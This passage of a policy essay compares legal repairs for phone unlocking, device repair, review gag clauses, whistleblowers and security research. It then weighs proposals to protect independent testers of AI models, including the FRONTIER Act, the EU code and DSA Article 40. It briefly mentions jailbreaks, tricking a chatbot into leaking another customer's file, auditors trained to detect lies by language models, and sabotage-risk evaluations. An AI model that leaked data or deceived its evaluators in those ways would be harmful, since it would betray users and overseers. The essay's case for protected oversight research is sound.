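Fixes by courts and officials can also be slow or easily undone. The researchers in *Sandvig* waited almost four years for a ruling, and participants told Pisaniello and colleagues that they were unsure whether informal protections, such as the charging policy, would last. Meanwhile, each study that researchers abandon deprives legislators of evidence they would need to write a better law.

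The strength of the defence depends on the conduct. For stolen passwords and copied designs, the old laws prevent real harm while barely hindering inspection. The defence is weaker for a researcher who decrypts the model on her own phone to see whether it treats accents equally. She takes nothing from the provider's servers, and she gives competitors nothing if she keeps the weights to herself. Section 1201 may still stop her, even though letting her proceed would not increase the piracy it was meant to prevent.

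## How legislatures repaired earlier mismatches

Section 1201 obstructed phone owners long before it worried people who wanted to decrypt an AI model, and Congress helped the phone owners in under two years. Legislatures have repaired, or tried to repair, several other laws that applied to people their drafters had not considered. Some of those repairs have lasted for decades, while others expire every three years, cover very few people or never became law.

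### Unlocking a phone

American carriers used to sell phones at a discount with a software lock that tied them to the carrier's network. Customers who wanted to switch carriers had to get past the lock, which section 1201 arguably forbade because the lock also guarded the phone's copyrighted software. But people who unlock phones want a cheaper contract rather than pirated software. The Librarian of Congress exempted unlocking from the ban in 2006, but in October 2012 let the exemption lapse for new phones, partly because carriers had begun to sell more phones unlocked. Anyone who bought a phone after 26 January 2013 needed the carrier's permission to unlock it.

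Sina Khanifar, who as a student had received a legal threat from Motorola for selling unlocking software, started a petition on the White House website. More than 114,000 people signed it, according to Public Knowledge, a consumer group that campaigned for the change. Both chambers of Congress passed a bill unanimously, and President Obama signed the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act on 1 August 2014, about 18 months after the exemption lapsed. He recalled in the White House's *Statement from the President on Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act* (2014) that his administration had also worked with the carriers on a voluntary agreement. The carriers, which had the most to lose, had therefore already made some concessions.

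The Act, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act*, replaced the Librarian's 2012 rule on phones with the 2010 wording. It left the copyright statute, including section 1201, unchanged. Congress had restored only a temporary exemption, which the Librarian could have let lapse again in 2015.

The lasting change is that a phone's owner may have a carrier or someone else unlock it for her, as BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, explains. Most exemptions are of little use to people who cannot break a lock themselves, and this provision eases that problem for phones. The Act also told the Librarian to consider including tablets and similar devices, which the Librarian added in 2015. It did not change other legal rights, so a customer who ended her contract early might still owe her carrier money.

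eWeek reports that an amendment to the phone-unlocking bill excluded people who unlock phones in bulk to resell them, and that Public Knowledge then withdrew its full support. The final Act dropped the exclusion, but it allows other people to unlock a phone only so that the owner or a relative of the owner can connect to a network.

Campaigners were already turning to the wider copyright law when the cellphone unlocking bill reached Obama's desk (Zaske, 2014, *As cellphone unlocking bill heads to Obama's desk, activists eye copyright law*). Representative Zoe Lofgren of California had introduced a much broader bill, the Unlocking Technology Act, in 2013. It would have let people break any digital lock for a purpose that did not infringe copyright, and share tools for doing so. This would have covered a researcher who decrypts the AI model on her own phone to test it for bias, but the bill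 never reached a vote.

### Repairing a medical scanner

Hospitals face a similar problem with ultrasound machines and scanners. Manufacturers put locks on the software that technicians use to diagnose faults, and independent repair companies have to get past those locks. In 2019 Philips sued one such company, Summit Imaging, partly under section 1201. Summit and another repair company petitioned the Copyright Office the following year, and in October 2021 the Librarian of Congress adopted an exemption for people who maintain and repair medical devices.

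The manufacturers argued that outsiders might make the machines unsafe. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had told the Office that it disagreed that an exemption would necessarily endanger patients. Two trade associations for the manufacturers sued the Library of Congress anyway. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that judges could review the Librarian's exemptions as they do other agencies' rules, which allowed opponents of any exemption to challenge it in court as well as before the Office.

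Supporters of existing exemptions filed 43 renewal petitions for the 2027 cycle, and the U.S. Copyright Office found "meaningful opposition" to renewing only one, the exemption for medical device repair. Its supporters must now prove their case again as if they were requesting it for the first time. If they fail, a technician who could lawfully bypass a lock on a medical device in September 2027 may be breaking the law by doing the same thing in November.

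Phone unlocking and scanner repair rest on the same kind of temporary exemption. The Librarian has renewed the phone exemption in every round since 2014, and the Register plans to recommend renewal again. Congress has already overruled the Librarian once to save the phone exemption, and hardly anyone still opposes it. Medical device manufacturers, by contrast, have a repair business to protect and can afford to oppose the scanner exemption every three years.

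### Honest reviews

Congress went further when companies used contracts to silence their customers. In 2009 Jen Palmer of Utah posted a complaint about KlearGear, an online shop that had failed to deliver her husband's order. Three years later the company demanded $3,500, citing a clause in its terms that barred customers from harming its reputation. When the couple refused to pay, KlearGear reported the sum to credit agencies as an unpaid debt. The couple sued, and in 2014 they won a judgment of more than $300,000 after the company did not respond to the suit.

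In 2014, California banned such clauses in consumer contracts, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill that became the Consumer Review Fairness Act in December 2016. The Act voids any clause in a standard-form contract that forbids customers to review a product, penalises them for doing so, or makes them hand over the copyright in their reviews. The Federal Trade Commission and the states can enforce it. The commission brought its first cases solely under the Act in 2019, against three small businesses.

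AI companies' consumer terms are standard-form contracts, and the Act protects a "performance assessment" of a product as well as an ordinary review. A researcher who tests Claude from her own account and publishes an accurate report therefore has a good argument that Anthropic could not use its clause on reputational harm against her.

Her argument covers only what she publishes. The Act does not address clauses that forbid scripts or jailbreaks, so a company that may not punish her for the report can still object to how she gathered the evidence. The Act also does not specify whether closing a reviewer's account is a penalty. It protects only individuals who accepted a contract they could not negotiate, so it does not cover a university that negotiated its own terms. Companies may still forbid the disclosure of trade secrets and sue over false statements.

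### Telling an official

The whistleblower protection in the Defend Trade Secrets Act passed faster than any other repair here because it was a small part of a bill that businesses wanted. An employee who suspects a crime may need to show somebody a confidential document, and her employer could sue her for it. Companies had brought such claims against people who gave the government evidence of fraud. The law professor Peter Menell had argued for a clear exception, and Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley added one in committee in January 2016. President Obama signed the Act that May.

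The exception gives a person immunity under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with their workers and contractors. If an employer fails to tell a worker, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker.

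An evaluator who works inside an AI company under a confidentiality agreement could use this immunity to tell officials that the company had lied in a legally required safety report, but not to warn a newspaper. She would also have trouble using it if what she had seen was dangerous but legal, which is quite possible when so few laws address AI directly. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a computer to get the documents.

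It may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the start, because the court had not yet established which documents he had taken or what he meant to do with them.

### Europe's right to take programs apart

In January 1989 the European Commission proposed that every member state protect computer programs by copyright. Decompiling a program, which means turning its compiled code into something a programmer can read, requires copying and translating it. Under the draft, anyone who did this would have needed the copyright owner's permission, even if they only wanted to build a product that worked with the program.

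Companies that made compatible products, including Olivetti and Bull, campaigned for an exception. IBM and other large suppliers opposed them, fearing that rivals would use decompilation to copy their software. The Software Directive of May 1991 was a compromise. It lets a lawful user decompile a program without permission, on several conditions:

- she needs the information to make an independently written program work with it;
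- nobody has already made that information readily available;
- she decompiles only the parts she needs; and
- she does not use what she learns for any other purpose, such as a competing copy.

Contracts cannot remove this right, or the broader right to observe, study and test a program while running it. The repair took a little over two years. It came before most of the damage because the Commission's critics changed the draft instead of waiting for lawsuits. The rules have lasted 35 years and were kept when the directive was rewritten in 2009.

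The EU's exception for decompiling software to make programs compatible suits AI inspection about as poorly as the American one, because testing for bias does not make two programs work together. In 2021, however, the EU's Court of Justice allowed a Belgian government agency to decompile a program it had bought in order to correct errors that affected how the program worked. An employer that had bought a biased hiring program might try to rely on that ruling, but a researcher who wanted only to report the bias would have a weaker claim.

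*Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Germany's main association of computer scientists, says it is unclear whether the German right to correct errors in software includes decompilation, even when the error is a security flaw. It calls on legislators to add a right to decompile software to find and report flaws.

### Belgium and Portugal protect people who report flaws

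European countries have their own versions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and several have made exceptions for people who hack systems to help secure them. Petersen and colleagues count seven European states that expressly allow ethical hacking and two more that do not prosecute it in certain circumstances. They consider Poland's rule the most liberal, because it exempts anyone who acts solely to make a system secure.

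Belgium made hacking a crime in 2000, added an exception for researchers in 2022, and moved that exception in 2024 into the law that implements the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity. To qualify, a researcher must not intend to harm anyone and must do only what is necessary and proportionate. She must notify both the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding a flaw, and send a full report within 72. She may not publish the flaw without the centre's consent, which protects companies while they fix it but also lets a government agency block publication.

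Portugal followed in December 2025, also as part of its NIS2 law, as HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* explains. The exception came into force on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). It protects only researchers who look for flaws they did not create, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research*. They may not seek profit beyond their normal pay, disrupt the system, trick its staff or steal passwords. They must promptly report what they find and delete any data they obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*.

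Both countries limit the protection to security, as the Librarian did in the 2015 American exemption for security research. A tester who tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's file could probably use either country's exception, but someone who gets past an access barrier to test the chatbot for bias could be prosecuted.

### Germany's draft and Britain's promise

German computer scientists have complained about their country's computer crime law since Germany tightened it in 2007. The law punishes anyone who gets past a security measure to reach data without permission, whatever their motive, and it also punishes making or sharing tools designed for the purpose. A researcher who reports a flaw therefore admits to committing the offence. Petersen and colleagues write that many people instead report flaws through the federal cybersecurity agency or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers'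 association run by volunteers, and that both receive more reports than they can comfortably handle.

A programmer found a serious flaw in online retail software from the company Modern Solution. The passwords he found were not encrypted, but a regional court in Aachen still treated them as a security measure. The courts convicted him even though he was trying to protect customers' data, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court turned down his complaint.

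In November 2024 the German justice ministry drafted a law to separate security research from conduct that deserves punishment (BMJ 2024). Access would no longer have counted as unauthorized if a researcher needed it to find a flaw and meant to report the flaw to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal agency. The draft also raised penalties for serious attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, which gave legislators who wanted to look tough a reason to support it. It did not change the ban on hacking tools. heise online's *The new cybercriminal law* reports that the ministry thought the new exception would also protect people who made tools for research, but calls the wording too easy to misread.

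Heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* describes a more basic objection from critics, that police could still investigate a researcher before anyone decided that she qualified. For someone who works from home, having her computers seized in a search may be worse than the eventual fine. Petersen and colleagues propose making intent to cause harm part of the offence, so that prosecutors would have to prove it.

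The governing coalition collapsed within days of the draft. heise online's *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties* reports that civil society groups at a hearing urged parliament to pass the draft before the February 2025 election. Parliament did not pass it in time. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security researchers in its founding agreement, but in August 2026 Rudl's *Raus aus der Grauzone* still called the reform overdue.

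Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 itself filled a gap in older law. In the mid-1980s a hacker and a technology journalist got into Prestel, British Telecom's early online service, as Lord Clement-Jones recounts in Parallel Parliament's *Data Use and Access Bill HL* (2024). Prosecutors charged them under a forgery statute, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1987 because the statute did not fit their conduct, and the country's highest court upheld that decision in 1988. The Act then made unauthorized access a crime, with no defence for people acting in the public interest.

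The CyberUp Campaign, a group backed by the security industry, has asked for such a defence since January 2020. The government rejected two attempts to add one to a data bill, and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, warned that criminals could exploit it, according to Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws*. But in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence. Opposition members of parliament tried to force a review of the question in February 2026, through a clause described in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), and peers proposed another amendment in March. In May the government announced that it would change the Act through a National Security Bill.

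The plan may help very few people. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which relied on people briefed on it, a researcher could use the defence only if:

- she was a British national with an accreditation that about 300 people hold;
- she had done nothing more than scan systems connected to the internet;
- she had done the work herself; and
- she had stopped as soon as she found a flaw, without checking that it was real.

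Companies usually want proof before they fix anything, so the last condition would make many reports useless. Officials had also not said whether someone whose AI agent does the scanning counts as having done the work herself. The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* described the bill as forthcoming, which suggests it had not appeared by the summer.

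One researcher told The Record about raising these worries with a senior police officer, who replied that prosecutors would consider the public interest. Insurers and employers cannot rely on that assurance. The same article lists Germany among the countries with less restrictive laws than Britain's, but German computer scientists have spent 19 years trying to change theirs.

### Aaron's Law

The most ambitious American attempt to narrow the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act failed. In June 2013, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced Aaron's Law, named after Aaron Swartz, who had died that January while awaiting trial for downloading academic articles. The bill would have deleted the offence of exceeding authorized access and defined unauthorized access as getting round a technical or physical barrier, so that breaking a website's terms could not by itself be a federal crime.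 It would also have made it harder for prosecutors to charge the same conduct twice. Lofgren and Wyden reintroduced it in 2015 with Senator Rand Paul, but neither version got a committee vote.

Prosecutors and employers were powerful opponents of the bill because they relied on the words it deleted in cases against insiders, such as a police officer who sells records he is allowed to look up. In January 2015 the Obama administration asked Congress instead to raise penalties and cover insiders more clearly. Hackers had recently stolen data from the retailer Target and from Sony Pictures, which made it harder to persuade legislators to soften a law against hacking.

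Public anger did not make up for this. More than 50,000 people had signed a White House petition to remove the federal prosecutor whose office had charged Swartz, but it achieved nothing. Testers got part of what the bill had offered only in 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren*.

### What the lasting repairs had in common

The times in the table start from different events, so they give only a rough idea of which repairs were quick.

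| Repair | Type | Time taken | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocking, US | Exemption, restored by Congress | 18 months from lapse to Act | Expires every three years; renewed each time so far |
| Medical device repair, US | Exemption | About a year from petition to exemption | Expires in October 2027; opponents are contesting renewal |
| Consumer reviews, US | Void clause | Just over two years from first federal bill | Permanent |
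| Whistleblowers, US | Immunity | Under four months from amendment to Act | Permanent |
| Decompilation, EU | New right that contracts cannot remove | Just over two years from draft to directive | Permanent, since 1991 |
| Security research, Belgium | Defence with conditions | 22 years from the hacking offence | Permanent |
| Security research, Portugal | Defence with conditions | 16 years from the cybercrime law it amended | Permanent; in force since April |
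| Security research, Germany | Proposed exception | 19 years of complaints | Draft lapsed; new government has promised reform |
| Security research, UK | Proposed defence | Almost seven years of campaigning | Promised in a future bill |
| Aaron's Law, US | Narrower offence | Two attempts, in 2013 and 2015 | Failed |

The legislative repairs that look safest have no expiry date, so their opponents would have to persuade a legislature to undo them. Permanence matters most when a repair has wealthy opponents. Phone owners have managed without a permanent repair, but people who fix scanners may need one.

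Successful bills also tended to leave the main prohibition alone and protect a particular group or act, such as an employee who talks to an official or a customer who writes a review. Lofgren's two broad bills would have rewritten the prohibition for everyone, and both failed. But a narrow repair leaves out anyone its drafters did not consider. None of the computer crime reforms clearly covers testing for bias, and the gag-clause law helps a researcher doing such a test only after she has her results.

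Legislatures often passed repairs as part of larger laws. Whistleblowers benefited from a bill that companies wanted, and the Belgian and Portuguese exceptions are now in laws that the EU required. This approach does not always work, as British campaigners found when they tried to attach their defence to several bills and ministers objected. Agencies and diplomats have also made repairs, for encryption and for the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, but those took years too.

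Ten cases cannot show which of these features caused a repair to last. They come from different legal systems, and people remember them because they succeeded or failed in public. Nobody has a list of the mismatches that never attracted a petition or a bill. The features also overlap. The narrow bills had weaker opponents, so it is hard to tell whether careful drafting or weak opposition got them passed. Phone unlocking may be an especially poor guide, since millions of voters owned a locked phone and very few will ever want to test an AI model.

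A rule may last because it works or because so few people use it that nobody bothers to challenge it, so its survival does not prove that it is useful. Portugal's exception has been in force for only eight months, and researchers there do not yet know how prosecutors will treat someone who meets all but one of its ten conditions.

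## Writing a repair for AI inspection: the proposals compared

Few of the repairs that legislatures have passed would help a researcher who decrypts the AI model on her own phone to test it for bias. Anyone who drafts a law to protect her has to decide:

- which existing laws to change;
- who qualifies for protection, and for what kind of testing;
- what testers must do in return;
- whether a contract can take the protection away; and
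- whether companies must let testers in, or only refrain from punishing them.

Drafters in Washington and Brussels have made these choices differently in four texts.

### Four texts to borrow from

The Hacking Policy Council wrote the proposed exemption from section 1201 that the Copyright Office refused in 2024. The proposed text, which the council and Joint Academic Researchers attached to their memorandum, covered good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs" and took its safeguards from existing exemptions.

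Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act of 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the largest American developers pay for outside audits. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026)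 reports that OpenAI supports it.

| Choice | Hacking Policy Council | Article 40 | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Refused in 2024 | In force | Voluntary | Bill |
| Who qualifies | Anyone acting in good faith | Vetted researchers; nonprofits too, for public data | Independent evaluators the developer accepts | Auditors the developer hires; licensed verifiers at the biggest companies |
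| Subject | Bias and other harmful outputs | Systemic risks in the EU, including discrimination | Systemic risks from the most capable models | Catastrophic risks |
| Protection from legal claims | Section 1201 only | No general immunity | Promise not to retaliate | Immunity from most claims over catastrophes, for licensed verifiers |
| Right to be let in | No | Yes | Yes, free of charge | Yes |
| Publication | No rule | Researchers must publish their results | Developer can normally delay it by 30 business days at most | Developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days |

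### Why repairing one law can fail

Even if the Copyright Office had adopted the council's wording, the phone researcher's contract would still have banned reverse engineering, and the company could have closed her account. The council and its academic allies told the Office that their exemption "would not change terms of service", and they warned in their draft that it was no defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Librarian of Congress had no power to change terms of service or the Act.

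Congress could go further. To protect the phone researcher fully, a federal statute would have to:

1. exempt good-faith research from section 1201, including the ban on sharing tools, and from the access offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act;
2. void contract terms that forbid such research, as Congress did for terms that forbid honest reviews;
3. establish that the research is not an improper means of acquiring a trade secret; and
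4. stop providers from closing accounts because of it.

The last item is the hardest to draft, because a company that cannot enforce a term can still refuse to serve a customer. Of the four texts, only the EU code deals with this directly. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing or for publishing the results. Closing an evaluator's account as punishment would break that promise. But the promise protects only evaluators the company has accepted, and they probably could not sue to enforce it.

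A state legislature could narrow its own computer crime law and void contract terms, but it could not change the federal statutes. If it ordered companies to restore accounts, they might argue that Section 230 protects their decisions, as Meta did after closing a news site's page. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the proposed FRONTIER Act would bar new state rules on third-party audits for catastrophic risk but preserve laws that apply generally. If it passed, a state could probably still void a contract clause, but it might not be able to make developers admit people who test for catastrophic risks.

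No state or federal bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to include a safe harbor for people who test AI without an invitation. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report serious incidents to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it would not protect them from a lawsuit over how they found out. Officials would have to review developers' reports but not the public's. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a heading for whistleblower protections, but the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none. The closest American precedent is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a 2023 Senate bill on social media that did not pass. It would have protected researchers who collected public posts automatically and followed privacy rules.

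### Who qualifies, and to study what

To get a platform's internal data under Article 40, a researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, decides whether she qualifies. This vetting is reasonable for someone who will read a company's records, but it would be excessive for someone who only wants to avoid being sued for inspecting her own phone. It would also exclude the independent researchers who already struggle to get permission. A drafter could instead protect everyone who behaves responsibly, and require vetting only for those who want access to a company's systems.

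The subject of the research matters as much as the researcher's credentials. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. A hiring model could unfairly reject thousands of Black applicants without coming near that threshold. Discrimination is also not one of the four risks that signatories of the EU code must always assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

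Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers discrimination, because the Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk. But it applies to an AI product only if the European Commission designates the product as a very large platform or search engine. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, well above the 45 million needed for designation. A vendor of hiring software would have far fewer users.

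The Hacking Policy Council's definition would suit the hiring study best, but it required the results to be "used primarily to promote the trustworthiness of the AI system". A journalist who concludes that nobody should use a system is not obviously promoting its trustworthiness, so a drafter should widen the condition to include research meant to inform the public. Senator Mark Warner suggested the simpler approach of extending the existing security exemption to "safety" flaws and defining safety to include bias. The Justice Department borrowed the security definition for its charging policy, so it could easily borrow a wider one too.

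### What testers should owe in return

The council's wording did not require testers to tell the developer anything. Most reformers would add such a duty, but it is harder to decide how long testers should then have to wait before publishing. If a tester has found a way to make a model reveal customers' files, a delay protects the customers while the developer fixes it. But publishing that a model scores women's résumés lower gives attackers little to use, and a delay means more women get unfair scores. A good rule would therefore require a delay only when publication would help someone cause harm.

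The EU code lets a developer delay publication for at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. Longpre and colleagues proposed a longer delay, usually 90 days. Belgium sets no limit and requires the national cybersecurity centre's consent to publish, which is riskier for a tester whose findings embarrass the government.

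The code also sensibly requires an evaluator who comes across confidential user data to collect no more of it than she needs, not to spread it, and to delete it as soon as the law allows.

### Compelling companies to give access

Legal protection does not help a researcher who needs records that only the company holds. Article 40 is the best test so far of a law that requires companies to share such records, but researchers could not use it to request internal data until 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The early results therefore come mostly from disputes over public data.

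In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public posts and its application process put needless obstacles in their way. X had also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in the United States for collecting posts. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome. All three companies had been required to share public data since 2023, but the right did little for researchers until a regulator was ready to enforce it.

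The AI Act gives officials a stronger power. The Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access through an API or to the source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. An outside researcher cannot use these powers unless the Commission appoints her.

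U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test advanced AI models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to take part. The department would arrange independent assessments only "to the extent feasible", so outside assessors might never inspect the models.

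The FRONTIER Act relies on private inspectors instead. A developer that has earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety plan. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, who would report at least every six months on whether the plan was good enough.

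Under the bill, auditors and verifiers could both have access to whatever records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, but a developer could make an auditor work on its premises and restrict her notes and copies. The judges in *Pickett* had found similar limits inadequate. A developer's restrictions on verifiers, by contrast, must be "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets, and a verifier must describe any serious limits on access in her report. There is no obvious reason to give auditors worse terms.

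The phrase "reasonably necessary" is a better standard than a fixed level of access. Besides testing small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues trained auditors to detect lies by four openly available language models. Seeing one layer of a model's internals helped a great deal, but seeing more added little. On kinds of lies the auditors had not trained on, more access did not always help, while more computing capacity did. A statute that guaranteed full access for every audit would expose more secrets than some audits need and still leave a poorly funded auditor short of computing capacity.

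The FRONTIER Act would also repair part of the mismatch in export law. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could challenge it in court. The bill does not count giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation as deployment, so an order that suspended only deployment would arguably let testers continue. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June did not let them continue.

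### The dispute over publication

An inspector with good access may still be unable to publish her findings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once.

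*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over outside evaluators' publications until at least 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

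Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two days after the Reuters report, announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's and publish its own assessments. METR published the results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers.

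METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether its findings depended on them. It also described the missing evidence in general terms. The same conditions applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which could describe every cut that was important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell how much they are taking on trust, though they still cannot check the evidence themselves.

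That is a serious loss when experts disagree about how to measure the danger. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of whether people could lose control of AI is too young for evaluators just to certify that a company is safe. Other researchers need to see the evidence to develop better methods. Anthropic's concern about rivals is partly about safety, since faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous, but the company has an obvious interest in deciding which facts are too dangerous to share.

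Evaluators who depend on invitations may also censor themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies gave it "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR sent the companies its draft a week before publication as notice and did not ask for their approval. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that asked companies to accept conditions before evaluators moved in. An evaluator could refuse to start without these conditions, but the company could then choose another evaluator.

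The FRONTIER Act would make some of this a legal duty. A developer could redact a verifier's report only as far as reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets or public safety, and would have to describe and justify each redaction. Federal and state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction they thought too broad, and the department would have 30 days to decide. The bill gives the verifier no right to ask for a review, and its procedure does not cover the annual audits. It also exempts verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could not obtain the redacted parts from the government.

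This arrangement depends on Commerce officials being independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the administration had declined to publish its AI security framework. Congress could reduce the risk by letting verifiers and researchers appeal redactions to a judge, who could read the full report in private.

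### Developers' objections and how to draft around them

Developers worry that attackers would claim to be researchers. The law could address this by making protection depend on conduct, as Longpre and colleagues proposed. It could exclude anyone who used stolen credentials, disrupted a service, misused personal data or threatened to publish unless paid. Providers could still suspend a suspicious account during a test, but the independent review that Longpre and colleagues recommended would be compulsory. Testers could make that review easier by filing a dated plan with a university or regulator beforehand. Filing should be optional, or independent researchers would again need somebody's permission.

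The drafter must also decide who has to prove good faith. German computer scientists have proposed making prosecutors prove intent to cause harm. This protects researchers better than a defence at trial, but some reckless people will escape punishment.

Companies have much more reason to fear leaked secrets when an evaluator has access to their internal systems than when someone only asks a chatbot questions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes one way to reduce the risk. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn the most sensitive facts about unreleased models, and they refer to those models by codename. Under Article 40, a platform can object that a request would expose its trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides.

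Technical methods can also let an evaluator and a developer keep secrets from each other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini in which the evaluator, AVERI, did not have to show Google its questions and Google did not have to hand over its model. The method relied partly on hardware attestation, in which a chip provides evidence of the code it is running. Readers of the results still had to trust Google for some parts of the process, so a law should not yet treat this method as a complete substitute for access.

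Evaluators can also help decide whether a company's redactions are justified. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria. A statute could require that kind of check for every redacted safety report.

The strength of the cost objection depends on which right the law creates. Protection from lawsuits costs a developer little, because a researcher can pay the ordinary API price for her queries. A law that makes companies keep accounts open should not require those accounts to be free, since the Copyright Office worried that companies might cut cheap services in response to unwanted testing. Free access is easier to justify when a regulator or the EU code limits it to a few qualified evaluators.

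Compulsory audits cost more, and the FRONTIER Act would confine them to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would also lower verifiers' insurance costs by protecting them from claims over catastrophes unless they were guilty of wilful misconduct. That might attract more firms to the work, but people injured by a disaster could not sue a verifier that had carelessly approved a dangerous model. Developers could still sue a verifier for leaking their secrets.
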